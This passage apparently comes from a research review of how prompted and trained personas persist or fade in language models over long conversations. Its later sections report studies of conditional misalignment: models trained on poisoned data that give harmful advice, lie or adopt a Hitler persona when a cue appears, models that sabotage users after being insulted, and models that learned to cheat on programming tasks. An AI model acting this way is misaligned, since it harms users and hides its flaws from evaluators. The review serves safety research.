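Image questions give a second measure that does not depend on self-report. By one scoring method, the model got 40.6% right on a test of whether it misreads images. A prompt for high extraversion cut this to 14.1%, but the same prompt cut it only to 29.9% after a round of low extraversion. A round of high extraversion had hardly any effect on the later score for low extraversion, which was 22.4%, compared with 23.9% for low extraversion alone.

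The experiment shows that the two personalities interfered with each other, but it shows the source of the interference less clearly. Jia and colleagues added the second prompt to the conversation without removing the first, so the model's input contained two contradictory instructions as well as a reply in the old manner. They also had no comparison condition in which the first personality was unrelated to the second or absent. One round may be too short for the model's own replies to have gained much influence. The study covers only one model, because the prompting methods they tried did not work reliably on the other.

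### Why the same trait can vanish or linger

Prompted traits disappear in some of these experiments and persist in others, depending mostly on what remains in the context.

| What the context still holds | What happened |
|---|---|
| The persona prompt and many ordinary replies | Fictional characters faded towards the default Assistant |
| No persona prompt, but a rich exchange in character | Paul was still Paul |
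| No persona prompt, routine check-ins and another identity's system prompt | Paul gave way to Claude |
| A retracted claim, with the pressure and the model's answers in view | The wrong answer kept about two-fifths of its pull |
| Nothing from the earlier dialogue | The wrong answer lost all its pull |

A model's earlier replies reinforce whatever behaviour they show, so the same process can make a persona outlast its prompt or fade while the prompt is still there. Replies in character prolong the persona. Ordinary replies weaken it, which may have happened in the task dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

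The default Assistant and the model's knowledge, however, are in its weights and need no support from the text, while a persona or a false claim depends entirely on it. If the conversation gives the persona or claim only weak or mixed support, the model should therefore usually revert. This would explain why a mild persona fades even when no one argues against it, and why the wrong answers persisted most on questions the models knew little about.

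Residue also shows that an effect can be local and still fairly deep. It depends entirely on the text being in the context, since deleting the text removed it in every pair that Shnaidman tested. While the text remained, though, much of the residue survived a retraction, a system message and an instruction to double-check.

Summarizing the conversation may or may not remove an unwanted trait, depending on what the summary keeps. Shnaidman's fixed summary contained only two points, that the dialogue had concerned a factual question and that no user claim counted as evidence, and it restored 11 of 14 pairs. Coding software's summaries of long sessions hardly changed the model's loosened manner, perhaps because they keep the working material that brings it out.

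## How personas trained into the weights hold up over long conversations

A persona trained into a model's weights can drift during a conversation, even though the conversation doesn't change the weights. This is possible because the weights hold other characters too. The default Assistant is a trained persona, and Lu and colleagues saw it drift in therapy-like conversations.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted personas faded across a hundred rounds of conversation. A fair test of trained personas would be to train one of those personas into the same model, remove the prompt and run the same hundred rounds. Nobody seems to have done exactly that. Researchers who train personas usually leave the persona prompt in place during testing, so they compare a prompt plus training with a prompt alone.

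### Training a character or training an actor

Studies of "trained personas" also differ in what the training teaches. Some train a particular character into the weights. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models of 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts of a court, a school board and a district council, so that the models would talk like the named judges and councillors in simulated public meetings. In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote classroom dialogues in the manner of ten types of student, such as anxious or careless. They then trained three smaller models on each type separately, producing 30 versions in all.

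Other researchers train models to play whichever character the prompt describes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay faithful to the therapy patient, student or chat partner in its prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on the dialogue of more than 8,000 characters from books, but the prompt still has to say which character to play. Much of what the model learned carried over to characters it had never seen. On CharacterBench, a role-playing test graded from 1 to 5, it scored 3.44 with new characters from familiar genres, close to its overall 3.51.

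Training of this kind makes prompted personas last longer. It says little about whether a persona held only in the weights would last.

| Study | What the training taught | Persona text during the test | Compared with | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | To keep to the persona in the prompt | Full description throughout | The untrained model and two other kinds of training | 60 utterances |
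| Xu and colleagues | To play a character from a short summary | Summary of about 100 tokens | Other kinds of training | 60 turns |
| Merrill and Srivastava | To speak as particular officials | Full description throughout | The untrained models with the same prompt | One simulated meeting |
| Zhu and colleagues | To answer as one type of student | Withdrawn during the conversation | GPT-4o, whose prompt they also withdrew | 10 rounds |

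The conversation lengths are in different units. Abdulhai and colleagues count each side's messages separately, so 60 utterances are 30 rounds. Xu and colleagues' notation groups a user message with its reply, so their 60 turns are probably 60 rounds.

### Training on top of a prompt

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the effect of length most directly. They paired the model under test with a second model that played the therapist, the teacher or another chat partner. A larger model judged whether each line from the tested model fitted its persona description, and the score is the share of lines that did:

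C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t)

Here P is the persona prompt, r_t is the tested model's t-th line, T is the number of those lines, and J is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent with P and 0 otherwise.

They compared three training methods, all starting from dialogues that three small models had written. Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded next line more likely. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) also uses recorded lines but labels each one as desirable or undesirable. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new dialogues and training makes its high-scoring lines more likely. The table gives the consistency scores for conversations of 10 and 60 utterances.

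| Training | Patient, 10 | Patient, 60 | Student, 10 | Student, 60 | Chat partner, 10 | Chat partner, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Supervised | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| KTO | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.63 | not given | 0.96 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The untrained model became clearly less consistent over a conversation only when it played a patient. As a chat partner it was more consistent in longer conversations, perhaps because people introduce themselves at the start, when a model has the most chances to invent details that contradict its description, such as a home town. Those early contradictions count for less in the average of a longer chat.

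The patient scores understate the fading, because each one averages over a whole conversation. The untrained model scored 0.638 at 40 utterances and 0.571 at 60. If the two sets of conversations went alike for the first 40 utterances, the last 20 must have averaged (60 × 0.571 − 40 × 0.638) / 20, or about 0.44. The same calculation for PPO gives 0.86. PPO therefore made the persona stronger at the start and slower to fade.

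Training did not always help, however. With KTO, the patient was less consistent than the untrained model from the start, and the persona had almost disappeared by the end. Supervised fine-tuning also made the patient less consistent. It worked very well for the chat partner, a role in which two of the three models that wrote the training dialogues were already much more consistent than Llama.

The model that judged the final conversations also supplied the reward in PPO training, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge likes. The judge saw each line without the surrounding conversation, and it could be harsh. It failed a patient with imposter syndrome for saying that his father had played down his own accomplishments, which is a believable origin for the condition. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may also penalise justified change, as Luo and Laban's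 embedding distances may. Another model rated the general quality of the trained patients' conversations at 85% for clarity but 40% for adaptivity. The researchers do not give the same ratings for the untrained model.

### Why the meeting results are weaker than they look

Merrill and Srivastava also kept the prompt in place for both the trained and the untrained models. They trained a classifier on real transcripts to guess which official had said a line, and applied it to simulated meetings. They measured drift as the change in the classifier's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting. Fine-tuning reduced the average size of that change from 0.128 to 0.080, and the trained model drifted less in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. The comparisons covered three models, three institutions and two transcript formats, one of which labels each utterance with an action such as proposing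 a motion.

The average improvement comes entirely from the court simulations. In four of the comparisons there, the prompted models lost a lot of accuracy by the end of the hearing.

| Court simulations | Change with the prompt alone | Change with prompt and training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with action labels | −0.448 | +0.127 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, without | −0.383 | −0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, with action labels | −0.302 | +0.160 |
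| Qwen-2.5-72B, without | −0.353 | +0.109 |

Ignoring signs, these four pairs reduced the total drift by 1.06. The reduction over all 18 pairs was 18 × (0.128 − 0.080), or 0.86, so the average drift in the other fourteen must have grown slightly, from about 0.058 to 0.072. Twelve wins out of 18 is also weak evidence, because a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 flips about 12% of the time.

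The court dataset is the smallest of the three, with ten hearings, and the simulations are short. Their clock advances by at least a minute for each utterance, so an hour's meeting has at most sixty utterances, and a tenth of it has at most six. Large differences between the start and end of a meeting could easily arise by chance. The direction of the drift is also somewhat uncertain. A caption in the paper defines drift as early minus late, which would turn the losses into gains, but the paper's discussion describes the negative values as late deterioration. The signs in the table follow the discussion.

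The software cut the meeting's history to the latest 1,024 tokens, the same limit as in training. However long the meeting ran, the model received only its last few speeches, so the prompt's share of attention could not keep shrinking. If the court losses are real, they must have another cause, most likely the recent speeches themselves.

The trimmed history may also explain why the trained personas often became more recognisable late in the meeting. Merrill and Srivastava point out that their training examples included earlier dialogue, whereas a simulated meeting opens with almost none. By the later stages, the context looked more like the training data. Trimming is useful for simulating meetings, but it means that the trained models never had to hold a persona across a long context.

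### How slips accumulate

Xu and colleagues explain persona drift by exposure bias, a known weakness of supervised fine-tuning on dialogue. During training, the model learns to write the next reply after a history that someone else wrote, usually one in which the character stays consistent. In a real conversation, the history includes the model's own replies. Sooner or later one of these breaks character, and the model has to continue from a kind of history that was absent from training. The slip also acts as an example for the next reply.

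A simple model shows why the mismatch matters more in longer conversations. Suppose a character that is currently in role slips with probability ε in each reply, and a character that has slipped returns to its role with probability ρ. If q(t) is the probability of being in character after t replies, then

q(t+1) = (1 − ε) × q(t) + ρ × (1 − q(t))

The table uses invented values and starts with the character in role.

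| Chance of a slip (ε) | Chance of returning (ρ) | 10 replies | 20 replies | 40 replies | 60 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Halving the number of slips raises the whole curve, but it still falls. Giving the character a chance to return makes the curve nearly flat, even though the character slips as often as before. If the character never returns, out-of-character replies accumulate faster than the conversation grows. With a 2% chance of a slip, the first ten replies contain about 1.0 on average, and the first twenty contain 3.7. For small ε and short conversations, the total grows roughly with the square of the length, as in the earlier theory of imitation learning that Xu and colleagues cite.

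Practising good single replies can reduce ε but may not teach the model anything about ρ, because the training data rarely shows a character recovering from a lapse. To learn to recover, a model has to train on conversations that contain its own mistakes and are long enough for those mistakes to have consequences. PPO trains the model this way, and it rewards each new line for fitting the persona even if the line before it did not.

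The results of Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on long dialogues is not enough by itself to make a persona last. Their supervised and KTO training used recorded dialogues of up to 60 utterances, and the patient persona still faded. PPO added training on the model's own conversations.

### Practice on forty-turn conversations

Xu and colleagues designed their method, on-policy self-distillation, around this problem. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has written itself, and "distillation" means that one model learns to imitate another's predictions. Here both are the same network with different information. The teacher reads a full character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student reads a shortened one. Training works as follows:

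1. The student converses as the character with a simulated partner, for 20 turns in the first stage of training and 40 in the second.
2. The teacher reads the student's conversation and, at every token, computes the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

In the second stage, the student is given only about 100 tokens describing the character's identity and personality, while the teacher still has the character's history, knowledge and way of speaking. For example, a full profile of Sherlock Holmes mentions his monograph on tobacco ash, but the summary does not. When the conversation turns to ash, the teacher's predictions favour the monograph, and the student can match them only by learning to connect the two.

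The training loss mixes two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the student's predictions and the teacher's:

L = Σ_k [(1 − α_k) × D(student ‖ teacher) + α_k × D(teacher ‖ student)]

The sum runs over the tokens k. The first term penalises the student for favouring words that are unlikely under the teacher, which suits catchphrases and facts. The second penalises it for neglecting words that are plausible under the teacher, which keeps small talk varied. The weight α_k lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the teacher's uncertainty at that token, so the loss penalises unlikely words most heavily where the profile determines what the character would say.

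Xu and colleagues compared methods in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, always with the short summary in the prompt. For multi-turn reinforcement learning, they used their own reconstruction of Abdulhai and colleagues' approach. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how well replies match the character's profile.

| Training | Whose conversations it used | 10 turns | 60 turns | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
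| Supervised | Recorded character dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | The model's own | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-distillation | The model's own, up to 40 turns | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

Distillation from a separate, much larger teacher, without using the student's own conversations, started near the level of reinforcement learning but lost 16.5 points. The ordering fits the explanation that slips accumulate, since the two methods that trained on the model's own conversations lost least. By turn 32, the supervised version of Holmes described a generic morning of breakfast and newspapers, while the self-distilled version replied that "Routine is the enemy of the observant mind".

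The comparison with supervised training is not quite even, because the supervised models trained on full profiles and were then given only the short summary at test, whereas the self-distilled models trained with the summary. The curves also leave out the untrained model, so they can't show how much more slowly a trained persona fades than a prompted one. Xu and colleagues report single training runs without error margins, and nobody has trained the same method on conversations of, say, 5, 20 and 40 turns to see whether the persona fades more slowly as the training conversations get longer. Removing the model's own conversations lowered scores more than removing any other component, but the team measured this on standard role-playing benchmarks, one of which uses five-turn dialogues, and not at 60 turns.

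They also did not test recovery directly. One way to do so would be to insert an out-of-character reply into the history and see how soon each model returns to the role. The training probably teaches recovery only from small lapses, because a filter, which accepted 72.3% of conversations, discards those that stray too far from the character.

### Fading or running out of facts

Part of the decline may also come from how well the model learned the character's history, based on one component that Xu and colleagues tested at several lengths. They trained a version whose student could still see that history during the second stage, so it had less need to learn it. This version and the full method scored almost the same at 10 turns, with scores of 88.2 and 87.9. At 60 turns, this version scored 79.5 and the full method scored 83.0. In the 60-turn dialogues, the version with less need to learn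 the history contradicted its own backstory 23% of the time, compared with 8% for the full method, and gave vague answers to questions about its past 31% of the time, compared with 12%.

Those failures seem to come more from missing information than from drift. In this set-up, a long conversation goes further into a character's life and soon reaches details that a 100-token summary leaves out, so the model must invent something or stay vague. Storing the facts in the weights solves that problem, but a longer prompt might too.

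Another result in the paper suggests that a longer prompt can do better, at least in short dialogues. The table shows CharacterBench scores for each version of the character description.

| Model | Short summary | Full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.91 | 3.81 |
| Supervised | 3.00 | 4.23 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 4.35 |
| Self-distillation | 3.51 | 4.08 |

Close to the prompt, the untrained model with the full profile scored higher than the self-distilled model with the summary, so a detailed prompt helped more than this training. Supervised training mainly improved the model's use of a full profile and helped little when the model had only the summary. This helps explain the supervised model's steep decline, since it was tested with a less detailed prompt than the one it had learned to rely on.

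Xu and colleagues measure this dependence by dividing the score with the summary by the score with the full profile. The ratio is 0.86 for self-distillation, 0.78 for reinforcement learning, 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.71 for supervised training. A higher ratio means the model relies less on the details in its prompt, but the ratio can also rise because the full-profile score falls. The self-distilled model did score lower with the full profile than the supervised one.

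The curve does not stay flat past 60 turns. Beyond that point, every method, including self-distillation, deteriorated faster, and models began to contradict statements from more than 40 turns earlier. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the context rather than the training, but give no figures for these longer dialogues. Sixty turns is only 1.5 times the length of the training conversations, so the training may have prepared the model for only about that length.

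### Taking the prompt away

Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of training requires testing both the trained and the untrained model with and without the prompt. Merrill and Srivastava test all four combinations in a side experiment on their system prompts. The table shows results for models that received the action labels. The "fool rate" is the share of generated lines that a classifier trained to recognise one official accepts as that official's. Attribution accuracy is stricter because a classifier has to pick the right speaker from all those in the institution. Each institution has six to eight speakers, so random guessing would be right about one time in seven.

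| Model | System prompt | Fool rate | Attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Untrained | Full | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Trained | None | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Trained | Full | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Training alone and prompting alone had almost the same effect, and combining them gave slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. A large part of a trained model's score therefore comes from the prompt when the model is tested with it, and the usual comparison can't show how much of the model's stability also comes from the prompt.

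A prompt can also weaken a trained persona. The full prompt includes statistics about the speaker, such as how often they ask questions. When Merrill and Srivastava removed only these statistics, the trained models' attribution accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.61 and their fool rate from 0.64 to 0.89. The untrained models changed much less. A trained model may need only a short description of the speaker, and further instructions may make it depart from what it has learned.

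These figures do not separate early replies from late ones. Only Zhu and colleagues removed the prompt and then tracked the persona over successive rounds. In a ten-round English lesson, three trained models kept acting as the assigned student after losing their instructions. All three scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for persona consistency in rounds 6 to 10, and the best, a version of Qwen3, averaged 0.920 overall. GPT-4o drifted soon after losing its instructions, averaging 0.480 with wide variation and falling below 0.50 in the later rounds.

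The result follows from where each persona is stored, and it can't show how much training adds when the prompt remains. The study's main consistency test is better evidence of that, because it gave the persona to both trained and untrained versions of the same models.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.795 | 0.841 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.723 | 0.834 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0.677 | 0.837 |

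Training improved Qwen3 by less than 0.05 when both versions had the persona in their prompts, but trained Qwen3 beat GPT-4o by 0.44 once the instructions were gone. The two tests differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that training helps mainly when the prompt is missing, as one would expect if the prompted persona were local.

The scores also need some caution, because the judge is told to reward natural expression over obvious signs of the trait and to penalise formulaic replies. This may be why conscientious students, whose answers are supposed to be orderly, scored lowest after training (0.731), and anxious students, who hesitate and repeat themselves, scored highest (0.901). Zhu and colleagues also say little about how they ran the ten-round lesson, including when they removed the instructions and how many lessons they ran. Ten rounds is too short to compare with the hundred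 rounds over which prompted personas fade.

Merrill and Srivastava could test whether the persona in the weights fades more slowly than the one in the prompt by scoring the first and last parts of each simulated meeting separately under their four conditions. They already have the trained models and the meetings, but they would have to stop trimming the history to 1,024 tokens, since otherwise the model would see no more text before the later speeches than before the early ones.

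## When trained traits meet contrary context

Most tests of trained personas over long conversations kept the persona prompt in place, so the prompt and the weights both favored the persona. Measuring how deep a trait goes requires putting the two in conflict. Maiya and colleagues trained a persona into a model, then had it continue a conversation that had begun without the persona. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, training a persona out of a model and then requesting it in the system prompt throughout the conversation.

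### Continuing after an ordinary reply

Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one, into three small open-weight models. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character, and then trained the model in two stages:

1. In distillation, a larger model answered questions with the statements in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without them. Training then made the small model more likely to reply in character and less likely to reply in its usual way.
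2. In introspection, the distilled model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers trained it further on these texts.

In a test of the result, the original, untrained model first answered a question as it normally would. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier predicted which of the eleven personas that reply belonged to. The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over the personas, where 1 is perfect.

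| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After both training stages, the models usually kept the persona even though the only earlier reply was out of character. After distillation alone, they fell back to the Assistant's manner more often. Both versions store the persona in their weights, so storing a trait there is not enough to make it deep. The introspective texts may have helped because they included whole conversations, whereas distillation trained the models on replies to separate questions. But the model stayed in character throughout those conversations, so it had no direct practice in recovering from a lapse.

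The pressure in this test was mild, since a single ordinary reply has only a modest effect on the next. The classifier had no category for the default Assistant, so it had to assign an ordinary reply to the persona that reply most resembled. This could inflate the results for personas close to the Assistant's usual manner.

The researchers did not run this test on prompted or steered models. They compared those methods in a separate experiment, adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 questions. One instruction told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its real identity. Models with the persona in their system prompt often went back to sounding like the ordinary Assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average, and adding introspection again worked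 better than distillation alone.

This is the most direct evidence that prompted personas are shallower than trained ones, but the instruction to drop the role-play was not an equal test of both. It cancels the prompt that makes a prompted model sarcastic, whereas a model trained to be sarcastic can obey it and stay sarcastic, since sarcasm is now its normal manner. The experiment therefore shows that training changed the model's default. An order to stop being sarcastic would have been a fairer test of how persistent the trait was in each version.

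Even before anyone applied pressure, a judge model found the trained replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Some of the prompted personas may have been exaggerated performances from the start.

### Requesting a persona that training has suppressed

Li, Shi and colleagues worked with five personas: flattering, impolite, apathetic, evil, and prone to confidently inventing facts. Each had a desirable counterpart, such as respectful for impolite. For each persona, they collected 400 pairs of answers. In each pair, the same model answered the same question, once when prompted to adopt the persona and once when prompted to adopt its counterpart.

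Their method edits the weights so that a prompt for the persona no longer puts the network into the matching internal state:

1. They average the difference in activations between the persona answers and the counterpart answers. This gives a direction v that represents the persona.
2. They record the network's state after it has read a persona prompt and a question but before it has started to answer. The position of this state along v is s_t.
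3. They record the original model's position under the counterpart prompt, s_c, and keep it fixed.
4. They train the weights to reduce the loss below.

L = max(0, s_t − s_c + m) + λ × (1 − cos(u_t, u_c))

The margin m sets how far below the counterpart the persona state should fall. The vectors u_t and u_c are what remains of the two states after removing the component along v, and λ is the weight on the second term. If s_t is 6, s_c is 1 and m is 1, the first term is 6 and reaches zero when s_t falls to 0. The second term keeps the rest of the state similar to the counterpart's, so that the model still gives a sensible answer. After successful training, a request to be rude leaves the network in much the same state as a request to be respectful.

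A judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed the persona, from 0 to 4. The suppression score is 25 × (4 − average rating), so it is 0 when the persona dominates every reply and 100 when no reply shows any sign of it. In the longer test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers kept the persona prompt in place for five turns. Each conversation began with one of 50 questions, followed by four scripted messages, and the model's own replies stayed in the history.

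| Persona requested | Unedited model, single question | Edited model, single question | Edited model, range over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3.6 | 100.0 | 94.5–99.5 |
| Inventing facts | 13.1 | 93.6 | 86.5–92.0 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 98.0–100.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 98.0–100.0 |

None of the five personas came back steadily as the conversation went on. The score for inventing facts dipped to 86.5 on the second and third turns, then rose to 92.0. The flattery score was 99.5 at the start and 95.0 on the fifth turn.

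The later turns are a weaker test than they appear. Once the edited model has answered politely, that reply stays in the context and makes another polite one more likely. The scripted messages also contained no request for the persona, which appeared only in the system prompt. The first reply is the cleanest test of the weights against the prompt, because no earlier replies influence it.

The trained weights did not always override the context as clearly on other models. For flattery, the edit raised the suppression score to 79.6 on Qwen3.5 9B and 77.9 on Gemma 4 12B. On the larger Gemma 4 31B, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and the score reached 52.8, so roughly half of the flattery remained. They tried only one random seed per setting, and the five-turn test covered only the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

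The edit worked beyond the wording it was trained on. With newly written instructions and questions, the suppression scores on Llama were between 95.0 and 100.0, and the model stayed polite when the researchers translated the request for rudeness into four other languages. But the edit lowered Llama's average on four general tests from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 66.1, depending on the persona, and made some answers evasive. When a user asked whether to spend an emergency fund on a medical bill, the model edited against impoliteness said it couldn't give personalised advice and offered general guidance instead.

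The unedited model's scores are also evidence of how firmly trained traits hold. A single system prompt removed almost all of the model's courtesy, a trained trait of the default Assistant, but the model resisted the request to be evil much better. Developers train models both to follow the operator's instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so a trained trait may give way easily when training has taught the model to let a prompt override it.

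Prompted personas were also hard to remove by training against their words alone. In a shorter experiment, the researchers used an established unlearning method to train Llama away from a set of impolite answers. The model became less likely to reproduce those answers, but the suppression score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was still rude in different words. A persona can therefore survive quite a lot of contrary training when it is close to its prompt. Removing it took training aimed at how the network responds to the prompt.

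### Trained traits that depend on a cue

Trained traits can also be limited to certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated subjects. The remedies seemed to work on the usual test questions, but the misbehaviour came back when the researchers made those questions resemble the bad training examples.

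In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. When asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

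They got larger effects with insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, none of which is about programming.

| Training | Model | Cue added to the questions | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | The same request | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
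| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | GPT-4o | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |

The cue determines when the trait appears but does not limit it to one subject. With a cue present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied on subjects unrelated to code. When asked about gender roles, one model trained on the teaching examples said that women belong in the kitchen.

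Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only where the input has features of those examples, such as a code template. Adding good examples from other contexts to the training data discourages the general change much more than the conditional one, because a model that misbehaves everywhere fits the good examples badly, while one that misbehaves only around code fits both sets. This account also explains why the fish recipes had to be the only poisonous ones. If poisonous recipes had been spread evenly over all dishes, the presence of fish would not have helped the model predict when to misbehave.

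Like a prompted persona, these trained traits appear only in some conversations, but they don't depend on an instruction in the context. The fish-recipe trait is available in every new session but appears only when the conversation resembles part of its training.

A cue can bring out a trained trait even if it doesn't describe that trait. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Every example came with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop a bad trait from spreading by supplying a harmless reason for it during training. With no system prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the inoculation prompt did so 31% of the time. With the prompt restored,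 the inoculated models did so nearly every time.

The models also adopted the character at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied a lot between training runs. A persona set by a prompt depends on what the prompt means, so an instruction against it should weaken it. In these models, the instruction brought the character out, apparently because it shared words with the training prompt. An operator who tries to suppress a trained trait with a prompt could therefore trigger it by accident.

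### Cues that come from the conversation

Sometimes the cue is something that happens between the user and the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting partway through. The helper stays friendly but switches from good advice to subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and the model wrote each story as a single reply.

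The researchers then had another model play users seeking advice on twelve everyday problems that did not appear in the stories. When the user stayed polite, the trained model never gave harmful advice. When the user insulted it midway, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4.1 without this training and 0.9% for a version trained only on harmless stories, so the insult alone had little effect.

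Unlike a fading persona, this trait appeared only after the insult. The model then usually sabotaged the user for the rest of the conversation. Its harmful replies stayed in the context, so either the weights or those replies may have kept the behaviour going. Deleting the insult and the first harmful reply from the history would help separate the two explanations.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* tested whether a trigger has to come at a particular point in the conversation. The researchers trained a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which being told not to do something made helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. They swapped the animals in half the training sets. In the main test, the trigger came after two turns of ordinary dialogue, and the model showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations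 and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

The trigger also worked in the user's first message, although in the stories it always came after a few turns. So the trait depended more on the trigger than on its position in the conversation. But these conversations were short, and it is unclear whether the trigger would work as well after fifty rounds.

A system prompt could also change which of the two trained quirks appeared. When told to be dismissive, the model switched from the helpful character's animal to the dismissive character's. A prompt can therefore add a temporary trait or bring out trained behaviour that the default Assistant seldom shows. Testing a model only as the default Assistant would mostly miss that behaviour.

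Training on stories can produce a trait that appears without a trigger. In a third set of stories, the narration hinted through body language that a helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time, compared with 16% when the stories hinted at the opposite preference and 43% when they hinted at neither. The preference extended to tasks that the stories had not mentioned. The model chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films 61% of the time after stories that hinted at a preference for spreadsheets, and 32% after stories that hinted at the opposite.

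These stories didn't tie the preference to any event in the conversation, whereas the sabotage stories showed good advice before the insult and bad advice after it. This fits the explanation from Dubiński and colleagues that a trained trait tends to become conditional when the training data also include examples of when to leave it out.

### Removing a trained trait by further training

Unlike contrary text, contrary training changes the weights that hold the trait. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and used a judge model to count the misaligned ones.

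The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. On this evidence, the repaired alignment was more robust than the misalignment.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with bad medical advice. The apparent resistance came largely from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. The paper is less clear about whether realignment was still as quick with matched lengths. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results section mainly describes the model becoming misaligned again.

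Rao and colleagues do not explain why length mattered. The model may have learned to associate long answers with safe advice and short ones with risky advice. It would then have looked safe on open-ended questions that drew long answers while remaining misaligned in short ones, much as the fish-recipe model looked safe until the conversation turned to the sea. Scoring long and short answers separately would test this, but the paper does not report those scores.

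Whether a trained trait survives further training therefore depends partly on the contexts in which researchers test for it. In the experiment with 10,000 ordinary chat examples, the training removed nearly all of the trait. Even with the coding cue, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence from their mixed datasets, where more than a fifth of the answers were misaligned.

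They also cite a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The safety training used chat-style prompts, so it removed the trait mainly in similar contexts. Rao and colleagues tested only the standard questions, with no cue from the training data, so their figures don't establish whether the 40 safe examples removed the misalignment or only confined it to contexts that resemble the risky advice.
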